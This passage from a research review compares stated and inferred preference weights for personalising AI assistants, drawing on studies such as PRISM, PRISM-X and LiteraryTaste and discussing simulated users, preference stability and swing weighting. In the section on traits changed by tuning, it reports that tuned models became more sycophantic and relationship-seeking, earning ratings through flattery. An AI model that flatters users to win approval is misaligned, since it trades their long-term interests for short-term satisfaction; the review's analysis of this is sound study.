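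Six conversations were not enough to learn each person's weights. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Their simulations showed that so little data would produce a correlation about this low even if the differences between people were real. For length, the expected correlation was 0.044. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long a test must be to give reliable results, suggests that each estimate would need about 60 conversations for the correlation to reach 0.5. This is a rough guide, because it assumes that the extra conversations would be like the original ones and that the estimation method would stay the same.

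These results support neither stated nor inferred priorities, since neither beat a model that had no information about the individual. Of six direct comparisons between information from people's ratings and information from their stated priorities, only one clearly favoured the ratings, mainly because the stated priorities had made predictions worse. Supporters of inferred weights can say that the system had too little data, while supporters of stated weights can say that the survey should have asked about things like length instead of broad qualities. Chen and colleagues suggest asking about length directly, but nobody in PRISM set a length slider before a conversation, so the data can't show how well one would predict ratings.

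The survey also differs from a real settings page in that participants' answers had no effect on the responses they received. Someone using a slider can see what it does and move it again if they dislike the result, so the final setting may reflect their preferences better than a single survey answer.

The age of the data is another limitation, especially for the result about length. The models dated from 2023, their median response was only 57 words long, and a length limit cut off 12.9% of responses mid-sentence. People who preferred 90 words to 50 might not prefer 900 to 500, so the finding may not apply to current assistants, whose answers can be much longer. Chen and colleagues wrote their analysis plan before estimating any of the main results but did not register it publicly. They added the study of written requests and the comparison of different measures afterwards, so both need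 confirmation in new data.

### Readers and their stated tastes

Creative writing should be a good test of inferred weights, because taste in writing is personal and hard to describe. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people about their reading habits, favourite genres and reasons for reading, and about how much they valued 12 qualities such as original style and rich characters. Each person then chose the text they preferred in each of 100 pairs of short texts, mostly extracts of about 150 words. Three people judged each set of pairs, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance (average kappa 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

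The researchers trained models on 90 of a reader's choices, tested them on the other 10, and repeated this until they had tested on every choice. They also built models that used what readers said about themselves, including their demographics.

| Information about the reader | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 choices | Fine-tuned language model | 75.8% |
| 90 choices | Logistic regression | 62.4% |
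| Survey answers | Shared regression, adjusted for each reader | 62.4% |
| Survey answers | Prompted language model (o4-mini) | 61.4% |
| 90 choices, summarised as a written profile | Prompted language model (o4-mini) | 61.4% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use. The gap between 75.8% and 62.4% seems to support them, but the 75.8% is probably too high. They tested the fine-tuned model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best accuracy. If they did this separately for each set of ten test pairs, luck could have raised the figure a lot. A model that guessed at random, with ten independent tries at each set, would average about 74% if only its best try on each set counted. The real rounds were not independent, because each continued from the last, so the inflation would be smaller. Readers cannot tell from the published figure how much of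 it is due to luck.

The logistic regression did not have this advantage, and it did about as well with a reader's 90 choices as the shared regression did with the survey answers. The prompted language model also did equally well with either source.

The questionnaire may contribute less to the shared regression's success than it appears to. The regression starts with one set of weights for everyone and uses the survey answers only to make small adjustments. The common weights were not tested on their own, so all of the regression's success could come from tastes that most readers share. Chung and colleagues trained a pooled model that reached 67.7%, but it predicted the majority's choice in each pair rather than each individual's.

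Some survey answers did match what people chose. The researchers grouped readers by the qualities they favoured in the texts. All nine members of one group, which tended to choose texts with suspense, had said they liked crime, mysteries or thrillers. Other answers were too common to distinguish users, as were the importance ratings in PRISM. For example, reading to "expand my world view" was among the most widely shared answers in four of the six larger groups.

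### Choosing between one's rules and one's choices

Both of these studies use a person's choices or ratings as the standard for judging their statements. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) instead let people see both and decide which represented them better. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that need it. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go. At the time, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations, partly because staff often chose whatever was convenient.

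The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, donors and people from the recipient organisations. They had to weigh the distance a volunteer would drive against factors such as an area's poverty rate and how recently an organisation had received food. The researchers built one type of model by estimating a weight for each factor from participants' choices between pairs of possible recipients. For the other type, participants wrote explicit rules that scored each factor, and could add exceptions. The researchers then showed people how each model worked, with examples of its decisions, and asked which one best reflected their beliefs.

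Lee, Kusbit and colleagues did not expect people to arrive with a finished set of weights. Making choices would help participants develop a view across different situations, and writing rules would make that view explicit. Further choices would then show whether the rules worked in cases the participants had not considered. A gap between someone's rules and their choices was therefore something they could think about and resolve by changing either one.

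The researchers report that participants felt confident that the models they built represented their beliefs. As with the edited film profiles, this is evidence that people endorsed the models, not that the models were accurate. The researchers also found that the way people build a model may influence the beliefs they express, so comparing two models may not reveal a preference they already held.

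The food charity's decisions suit this process better than most requests to an assistant. Distance and poverty rates have clear meanings and available data, so the system was more likely to measure what the participant had in mind. The participants also had a reason to spend several sessions on the task, because the resulting policy would affect them and their community, whereas few people would put that much effort into deciding how long an assistant's answers should be.

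## Whether inferred weights beat a model shared by everyone

Chen and colleagues found that neither stated nor inferred weights improved on a pooled model, but they had only about six conversations from each person and tested predictions rather than personalised assistants. A more direct test is to let people talk to a personalised assistant and see whether they prefer it to an alternative, though the result depends heavily on which alternative researchers choose.

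A system that trains on users' choices learns what people in general like as well as what each user likes. If researchers compare it only with an untrained model, they credit personalisation with the gains from both. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used conversations with 1,000 simulated people to train an assistant that offers reminders and suggestions unprompted, then adapted it to individuals. They report better timing and interaction quality than untuned and direct-response baselines, but some or all of that gain could have come from the shared training. Measuring what personalisation added would require a comparison with a pooled model trained on the same data.

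### When knowing the user helps

A simple calculation shows how much there is to gain. Suppose an assistant must choose between answers A and B, and z is the probability that a given user prefers A. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) compares making one choice for everybody with choosing after the user is known:

success with one choice for everybody = max(average z, 1 − average z)

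success with a choice for each user = average of max(z, 1 − z)

Choosing for each user never does worse on average, but it doesn't always do better.

| Two users' chances of preferring A | Same answer for both | An answer for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) uses the same calculation to argue that personalisation becomes more necessary as preferences become more diverse. That is right when users disagree about which answer is better. But in the bottom row, the users differ only in how strongly they prefer A, so knowing who is asking makes no difference.

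Both papers also assume that the system knows each user's z. A system that has to estimate z can do worse than a pooled model. If it wrongly gave B to the user with a 0.6 chance of preferring A, that user's chance of getting the better answer would fall to 0.4.

Defenders of personalisation tend to argue from cases like the top row. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a pooled model that satisfies neither a user who prefers formal answers nor one who prefers casual ones, but both users in this example send an identical prompt. In practice, the casual user may well write casually, and a pooled model can learn that people who write that way tend to like casual answers.

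### The PRISM participants return

Kirk and colleagues compared an individually tuned model with a pooled one on real people. They used the 68,371 ratings that PRISM's 1,500 participants had given in 2023 to tune two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The pooled version learned from everyone's ratings without any record of who gave them. The individually tuned version used Personalised RLHF, described earlier, which puts each user's vector in front of the prompt as ten "soft tokens", lists of numbers that the model processes as if they were words.

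They added two other models for comparison, the generic Llama with no further training and a Llama model with a description of the user in its instructions. For some participants the description contained only demographics, and for others it also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from their stated preferences, conversations and ratings.

In September 2025, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, tested the four models without knowing which was which. Each person did four rounds, each on a different subject. One subject, emotional wellbeing, had not been part of the original study. In each round they typed a prompt, saw four responses and picked their favourite. They then talked with all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10.

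| Model | First choice | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Generic with user information | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Individual tuning improved ratings over the generic model, but the pooled model achieved three-quarters of the same improvement without using any information about the individual. Ratings for the individually tuned model were 1.46 points higher than for the pooled one on a 100-point scale. When participants' first choice was one of the two tuned models, they picked the individually tuned one about 53% of the time.

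Even this small advantage is uncertain. After a correction for multiple tests, the difference in ratings remained significant, but the differences in first choices and prices were just short of significance. There was no detectable difference between the two in the rankings participants gave after talking with the models.

Technical failures also complicate the comparison. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of a response, and the pooled model had more of these errors than the others. An error in the opening response lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The figures in the table adjust for this. When Kirk and colleagues instead dropped every round that contained an error, individual tuning gained 6.23 points over the generic model and pooled tuning gained 5.55, a gap of 0.68. Without any adjustment, the gap would have been about four points, mostly because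 of faulty servers.

The pooled model may also have been a little personalised, which Kirk and colleagues suggest as one reason for the small gap. Participants returned to the same kinds of subject they had discussed two years earlier, and the model had learned which answers people liked on those subjects. If this explanation is right, individual vectors might help more with people whose tastes the pooled data covers poorly.

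### What the experiment says about ratings, clicks and sliders

The individual vectors came from scores that people deliberately gave, so the result is evidence for active personalisation. It may not hold for a system that learns from engagement, because participants' behaviour and their explicit judgements identified the same favourite model only about 30 to 39% of the time.

A passive system that looked only at engagement could miss the benefit of pooled tuning. People rated the pooled model 4.33 points higher than the generic one, but the two were indistinguishable in how often participants wrote to them first and how much they typed. Participants wrote first to the individually tuned model slightly more often than to the generic one, and typed more to it.

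The experiment did not test sliders, so the poor result for the model with user information doesn't show that stated preferences fail. Users did not set weights, and the model had not been trained to follow them. Half of the instructions contained only facts such as age and employment, which are weak evidence of how someone likes answers written. These instructions received an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for the fuller profiles and 65 for individual tuning. Kirk and colleagues also warn that they used small models and did not optimise the instructions, and they expect prompting to work better with the strongest models.

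### How much of the advantage was length

Opening responses averaged 355 characters for both tuned models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the model with user information. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a response by 1.57.

By a rough estimate from these figures, length could account for most of the pooled model's advantage over the generic model and over half of the individually tuned model's. The tuned models wrote 49 characters more than the generic one, which would multiply their odds by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25. The observed figures were 1.31 for pooled tuning and 1.46 for individual tuning. The model with user information wrote 44 fewer characters, which would multiply its odds by about 0.82, and the observed figure was 0.80. Its instructions may have put people off mainly by making its answers shorter.

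The estimate treats the link between length and choice as causal, which the experiment can't establish. But the study's own adjustment for length supports the same conclusion. Individual tuning kept a significant advantage over the generic model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank much more. Length is also unlikely to explain the small gap between the two tuned models, since their opening responses had the same average length. This is the experiment's best evidence that the individual vectors contained something useful.

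Tuning changed other traits as well as length. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, and compared the two tuned models with the two untuned ones. The table shows each trait's change and how strongly it predicted ratings, after adjusting for length and the other traits. Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences.

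| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points per unit of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |

Multiplying the columns gives about 2.2 rating points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. Specific answers are probably better, but the other 1.8 points may not reflect a benefit to the user, since people may enjoy flattery in a short conversation and be worse off for it over months. Pooled tuning has the same problem because both models learned from the same ratings.

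### Simulated users who always disagree

Other studies report much larger gains. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF, one of the methods that mix shared basis rewards. They report that PReF, using fewer than ten answers from each new user, improved on a pooled reward model by 10 to 15% on AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a model separates preferred responses from rejected ones. Its responses also won about 10% more often on PRISM and over 25% more often on another dataset, Attributes. Poddar and colleagues' method, described earlier, beat a pooled model by 29 percentage points.

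Kirk and colleagues list both among the studies that relied on simulated users. Simulated users can make personalisation look better than it is, because researchers decide how much the users disagree. Poddar and colleagues, for example, tested only pairs on which their two kinds of user disagreed, so every test falls in the top row of the earlier table.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much users disagree in three datasets and how often the majority's choice matched each user's own.

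| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Match with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated | 100% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | Simulated | 87% | 33–93% |
| Reddit TL;DR | People | 49% | 81–87% |

Dong and colleagues define the "room for personalisation" as the gap between how well a pooled model predicts a user and how consistent that user is, because no method can predict a person better than the person's own consistency allows. The simulated users in P-SOUPS are perfectly consistent, so the room there is more than 40 points. They think real people's consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. If that means people would repeat about 90% of their choices, the room in TL;DR, which contains human judgements of summaries, is between 3 and 9 points.

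The results followed this pattern. Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR, all but one of the methods performed about equally well, and the exception did worse. However, TL;DR covers only summaries, and Dong and colleagues used just five people, so an assistant's users may disagree more. Tuning to individuals on the two simulated datasets also reduced scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%, but doing so on TL;DR barely changed them.

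### How well a simulated person matches the real one

Some researchers have a language model play a particular person, which should produce more realistic tastes than fixed rules do. Kirk and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the person's demographics and the person's own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave.

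In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's actual conversations and ranked the four models. Its top-ranked model matched the participant's in 40.1% of rounds. In a more realistic version, GPT-4o held its own conversations with the models before ranking them, and the match fell to 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Participants were not perfectly consistent either. The model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

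The simulations reproduced the average popularity of the four models almost exactly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. A simulation can therefore help predict which model most people will like even if it is poor at predicting whether a vector fits the person it belongs to. The simulation that ranked real conversations also reversed the order of the two tuned models, the most important comparison here.

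Part of the trouble was that the simulated users' rankings often depended on the order in which the models appeared. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position best 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. Human participants ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones, and tended to repeat details from their profiles. Inferring a preference is easier when the user keeps restating it than when it has to be learned from ordinary conversation.

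In this experiment, the simulated users did not give the individually tuned model a larger lead than people did, so the results don't prove that role-playing always favours personalisation. Kirk and colleagues describe their method as fairly basic. Newer simulators may be more faithful, but a developer would still need to check one against real individuals before relying on it to evaluate personalisation.

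### Results from real users' choices

Tests on records of real choices have mostly favoured pooled models. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built from the choices of 131 users of Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, and about 720 PRISM participants. The benchmark includes only pairs of responses on which five AI judges disagreed strongly, so that individual taste would matter as much as possible.

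Their own method, SynthesizeMe, infers a written description instead of a vector. A language model generates possible explanations for each of the user's choices, and the system keeps those that best help it predict the user's other choices. It then condenses them into a short persona and adds a few of the user's past choices as examples. The table gives accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B. Group preference optimisation is an older method that learns to predict choices from a few examples.

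| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no user information | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Prompted model with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Group preference optimisation | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe personas | 67.3% | 63.1% |

SynthesizeMe clearly helped the prompted model on Chatbot Arena. But the pooled reward model beat every personalised method that did not build on it, and adding personas to the pooled model made no reliable difference at any of the three model sizes tested.

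The comparison is somewhat unfair to the personalised methods because Ryan and colleagues trained the pooled model on much more data. They used the full datasets, including data from people who made too few choices to personalise for. The ability to use such data is also a practical advantage of pooled models, which can learn from a single choice by someone who never comes back.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, avoided the problem of unequal data by testing the shared and individual parts of the same model. They write each user's weights as

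user's weights = shared weights + the user's deviation

and fit both parts together. Setting every deviation to zero then leaves a pooled model trained on the same choices. They used 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, with a median of 225 pairs per person. The full model beat the pretrained reward model it started from by 3 percentage points. Setting the deviations to zero changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. A study that had compared the full model only with the pretrained one could have reported those 3 points as a benefit of personalisation.

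To check that their method could find individual tastes, they invented 60 users with known preferences that often conflicted. Individual weights predicted those users' choices 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single shared set. They also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, and the method recovered it. The method can therefore detect strong differences, so an inability to detect them doesn't explain its failure on real data. It could still have missed weaker differences, or ones that the pretrained reward model's representation of the responses had already lost.

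Eldagla and colleagues also attribute one previous success to a formatting error in the published code for LoRe, the other basis-reward method described earlier. Each chosen response was plain text, but each rejected one had brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. When they fixed the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%. They report that LoRe's creators confirmed in correspondence that the error had affected the published figures.

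### How much data from each person would be enough

Supporters of inferred weights can reply that most of these people supplied very little data. A typical PRISM participant in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark had five conversations, while someone who uses an assistant every day has hundreds a year.

The number of choices needed to learn a user's taste depends on how unusual it is. Suppose people in general pick the shorter of two answers half of the time. After n choices, the standard error of one user's rate is about 0.5/√n. If a user picks the shorter answer 80% of the time, it takes about 11 choices to distinguish them from the average by two standard errors. If they pick it 60% of the time, it takes about 100. Simulated users usually have strong tastes, so a method can learn them from a few comparisons. Real tastes may often be closer to the 60% case, and a user has many of them at once.

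Some researchers have recently claimed that very little data is enough. *P-GenRM* (2026), which generates an analysis of the user before scoring a response, relies on three of the user's earlier choices. In tests with simulated users, Dong and colleagues found that group preference optimisation needed 30 to 300 pairs from a new user to approach the accuracy of a model trained on all of that user's data.

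For real Chatbot Arena users, Ryan and colleagues found that SynthesizeMe's accuracy rose by almost 0.8 points with each additional choice between 2 and 15. With the largest model they tested, SynthesizeMe was 9.5 points behind the pooled reward model. At that rate, about 12 more choices from each user would close the gap. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the trend continues and that the pooled model gains nothing from the extra data. The trend may also partly reflect a change in who was tested. At each step, they kept only users with at least that many choices, so the group tested at 15 choices differed from the group tested at 2, and heavy users may be easier to predict.

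Eldagla and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the reply. Individual weights gave no benefit even for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250. For people the model had not seen, fitting a deviation from the shared weights to five pairs made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone, and with up to 50 pairs it was never better. If a few hundred choices were generally enough, some improvement should have appeared. But Eldagla and colleagues tested one kind of model on one set of response representations, and pairs from the same conversation may add less information than their number suggests. By the earlier estimate from Chen and colleagues' data, inferring even a moderately reliable weight on length could take about 60 conversations.

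Nobody outside the companies that run assistants can easily settle whether inferred weights beat a shared model. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset in which the same person scores several responses to one prompt and also answers a survey about their preferences. Much of the evidence against individual vectors therefore comes from the same 1,500 people. Ryan and colleagues note that academics have no large dataset of real users who return over hundreds of conversations, the kind of record a company would use to train a personal model.

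## How stable stated and inferred weights are

If a system estimates a user's weight on brevity at 0.6 on Monday and 0.3 on Thursday, the method may be so imprecise that it would have produced two different numbers on the same day. The user may also have asked for cooking tips on Monday and for help with a contract on Thursday, and want more detail about contracts. Or the user may have changed their mind. The two numbers fit all three explanations. Similarly, the split-half correlation of 0.02 in Chen and colleagues' data is about what so few conversations would produce even if nobody's priorities had changed. A slider that a user sets differently on two days is equally hard to interpret.

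### Preferences formed when someone asks

Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people asked to set weights often don't already have any to report. People construct many preferences when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument. One sign of this is the preference reversal, in which a person chooses A over B but gives B the higher numerical rating. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported such reversals in 1971.

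A constructed preference can still reflect something the person cares about. A user who sees a "caution" slider and thinks of drug doses may move it up, and the same user may move it down after reading a pancake recipe full of warnings. Both settings reflect real concerns without measuring a fixed quantity. Inferred weights have the same problem, because choosing between two answers may bring different considerations to mind than setting a slider does. When stated and inferred weights disagree, there may be no true weight to judge them against.

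Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect most of the instability to arise with ambiguous or value-laden questions.

### The range behind an importance rating

Even someone with settled priorities can set a slider wrongly, because a weight has a definite meaning only for a given range of outcomes. Suppose a user would accept 100 extra words in return for a rise of 0.2 in an answer's caution score. The system gives the shortest possible answer a brevity score of 1 and the longest a score of 0. If answers run from 50 to 150 words, 100 extra words lower the brevity score by a full point, so the weight on brevity should be 0.2 times the weight on caution. If answers can run from 50 to 1,050 words, 100 extra words lower the score by only a tenth of a point, so the weight on brevity should be twice the weight on caution,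 ten times larger than before, even though the user's priorities haven't changed.

| Range of answer lengths | Brevity, with caution at 1 | Brevity, rescaled | Caution, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 150 words | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 50 to 1,050 words | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

If the range widened and the user left the sliders at 0.17 and 0.83, the system would add as many as 1,000 words for a gain in caution that the user thinks is worth 100. The range could widen, for example, if a developer introduced a model that writes longer answers.

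Psychologists have tested whether people adjust their weights when the range changes. Monat's *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009) collects the results. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (1978) found almost no adjustment. They concluded that people judge importance against the outcomes they consider plausible in general, regardless of the options in front of them. In von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), adjustment averaged 0.34 on an index where 1 is full adjustment and 0 is none. Weights estimated by regression came closer to the correct adjustment than weights people stated directly, which favours inference, though both fell short.

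Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron found no adjustment in five of their six experiments, but substantial adjustment in the other, which used invented scales that participants could not relate to anything they knew. A caution score from 0 to 1 is similarly unfamiliar, so users might adjust better for an assistant than for prices or exam marks.

Swing weighting is the usual remedy. The user imagines an answer that is as bad as possible on every quality, here 1,050 words long and careless about risks, and picks the quality they would most like to move from worst to best. They give that swing 100 points and score the others in proportion. With the wide range, this user would give 100 points to length and 50 to caution, which rescale to 0.67 and 0.33, while with the narrow range they would give 100 to caution and 20 to length. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute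 Value Models*, compared this method with others in two experiments. The index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people had to say how much of one quality they would give up for another.

Monat objects that swing weighting is hard to do, and more than 61% of the participants in his experiments found ordinary importance ratings more straightforward. He would keep those ratings but fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst outcomes the person can realistically imagine. In his example of what can go wrong when the ends move, a buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and is choosing between three cars priced within $200 of each other. Stretching that $200 range across a scale from 0 to 10 makes the cheapest car beat the best one by 7.0 to 3.0. With correctly adjusted weights, the best car wins by about 8.2 to 1.8. An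 assistant that rescaled its scores for each batch of drafts could similarly give too much weight to a ten-word difference in length.

Many reward models score every response on one fixed scale, as Monat recommends, but a user who has never seen an answer with a verbosity score of 90 cannot know what that score means. The previews at the ends of Mallavarapu and Gu's sliders seem like a sensible way to show users the range without asking them to do swing weighting.

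### Agreeing with one's own words

*PRISM-X* followed up on participants' stated preferences after two years. In 2023, they had written two to five sentences about how an AI should behave. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed the returning participants their own text and asked whether it still reflected their preferences. Of these participants, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed, even though they had much more experience with AI by then. The share using it daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Only one theme in the preferences had become significantly more common, the wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

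When they had the chance, 46.8% of participants edited their text, which was two to five sentences long. Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small, with an average edit distance of 121 insertions, deletions and substitutions. If the units are characters, that is about a sentence's worth of change. Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much a preference has changed. Replacing "brief" with "detailed" reverses a request in at most eight character edits, and a participant could rewrite a whole sentence without changing its meaning.

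The 92% figure is weak evidence that weights are stable. Someone who wrote that they wanted accurate and concise answers could still agree with that sentence after coming to care far more about one than the other. People may also agree with a statement because they know they wrote it. A better test would be to have participants set their priorities again without seeing the old ones, then compare the two sets.

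Research on choice blindness shows that people can fail to notice when someone swaps their choice for another, and readily accept the new one as their own. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice on a separate page. On four trials per person, that page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 trials. One had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

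The original choices may still have been meaningful. Participants saw only one response on the second page, so some may have forgotten which text they had picked, and some who didn't report the swap gave explanations that matched their original choice. 40% of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong. Still, the result suggests that a user might accept, and even defend, a profile that wrongly records a preference for short answers. Wu also cites earlier work in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, so a system may change the preference it measures.

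### Making the same choice twice

The simplest way to test the stability of inferred weights is to give people the same choice again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to memories about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had originally found one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had found it slightly better.

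If a person picks their usual favourite with probability p, and the two occasions are independent, they will make the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so 68% agreement implies that people pick their usual favourite about 80% of the time. That is roughly the limit on how well any system could predict their choices. The estimate is rough because the group had only ten people, and anyone who moved from a slight preference to a tie would count as inconsistent.

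When two answers score almost equally, a user may choose inconsistently between them even if their weights never change. With the stated weights and a β of 5, the user picks answer A of the two ibuprofen answers with a probability of 0.61, so with constant weights they would make the same choice twice only 52% of the time.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). Over three to five sessions, 404 people decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. By this measure, people comparing an assistant's answers were about as consistent as people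 making the harder kidney decisions.

Ratings vary as well. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same PRISM participant had rated both. In 19.9% of these pairs, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Participants usually rated several responses at once, so part of the variation may come from the other responses, since a plain greeting might look better beside worse ones. Whatever the cause, a system that fitted weights to those three ratings would be learning from noise.

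### Different requests, different weights

A preference can be stable and still not apply to every request. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives the example of someone who once asked for explanations tailored to their profession and now wants a general overview. When the model had ordinary instructions to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the answer written with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without them in 41.9%. When it was instructed to include personal information wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

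These memories included facts and past events as well as preferences, so the results don't measure how much anyone's weights vary between tasks. The outcome also depended on the model, which can have the right information about a user and still use it badly. Under the ordinary instructions, participants preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without them by 59.5% to 30.7%.

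People seem to find it easy to judge when a preference applies, at least in clear cases. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, reports that two annotators agreed on 99.25% of 400 situations. But the situations were written for the benchmark, and real requests are often less clear.

*PRISM-X* offers some evidence that learned preferences carry over between topics. The tuned models' advantage over the generic one did not differ detectably between topics, even for emotional wellbeing, which the training data had not covered. Since the pooled model shared most of this advantage, the finding may reflect what people in general like more than any individual's vector.

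### When the person changes

Keswani and colleagues also estimated a separate set of weights from each session. The weights of people who gave inconsistent answers tended to shift more, but that would happen even if their priorities were fixed, because 60 noisy choices give an imprecise estimate of eight weights. Models from sessions further apart also agreed less (agreement had a correlation of −0.12 with the time between sessions). This is better evidence of real change, because random noise should not grow with the gap. The effect was small, and the sessions covered only about a week.

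Some participants relied on fewer patient features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later choices, or they may have been tired, in which case their earlier choices would represent them better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and recommend also collecting people's reasons.

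For an assistant, change makes old conversations misleading. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, select past messages by how much each one would help the model to produce the right answer:

value of a message = log P(answer | request, message) − log P(answer | request)

If a message raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, its value is log 3, or about 1.1. A message about a taste the user has since abandoned should score low even if it is on the same subject as the request. In real use nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the method trains a model to predict which messages will help. With one of the two language models tested, it averaged 84.9% across four benchmarks, compared with 64.1% when the language model received the user's whole history. The benchmarks are multiple-choice tests with known answers, so the method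 still needs testing on people whose tastes change without their saying so.

### Asking again, separating tasks and showing uncertainty

Giving recent choices more weight helps an estimate keep up with changes in a user's preferences, but it also makes the estimate noisier. If each choice counts 5% less than the one after it, even an endless history carries only as much information as 39 equally weighted choices. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 100 choices to detect that a user picks the shorter answer 60% of the time, so a system that discounts old choices this quickly would never reliably learn that preference. Asking the user again is easier, and it lets them say whether they have changed their mind or were just in a hurry last week. The question should show the current range of answers, and the system should hide the old setting until the user has replied.

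If a user's priorities depend on the task, asking again will only produce another average across tasks. The user needs separate weights for, say, cooking and medical questions. Separate sliders for each task give the user more settings to maintain. Inferring weights from scratch for five kinds of task would require about five times as many choices from the user, so it makes sense to start each task from the user's general weights and adjust them as evidence accumulates.

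When the method itself is imprecise, the system should store a measure of uncertainty with the vector. Poddar and colleagues' encoder does this by estimating a spread for each dimension. In the ibuprofen example, the short answer scores higher once the weight on brevity passes about 0.29, if the other weights shrink in proportion. If the system estimates that weight at 0.35 with a standard error of 0.03, the chance that the short answer suits the user better is about 98%, and the system can simply give it. With a standard error of 0.1, the chance is only about 72%, and it would be better to give the short answer and offer more detail.

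## Whether people use preference controls, and what the default decides

Asking users to set their priorities again, or separately for each kind of task, helps only the people who do it. Everyone else gets the default. Suppose the default suits a share d of users, and a share u of the others find the control and use it to fix the problem. The system then suits this share of its users:

d + u(1 − d)

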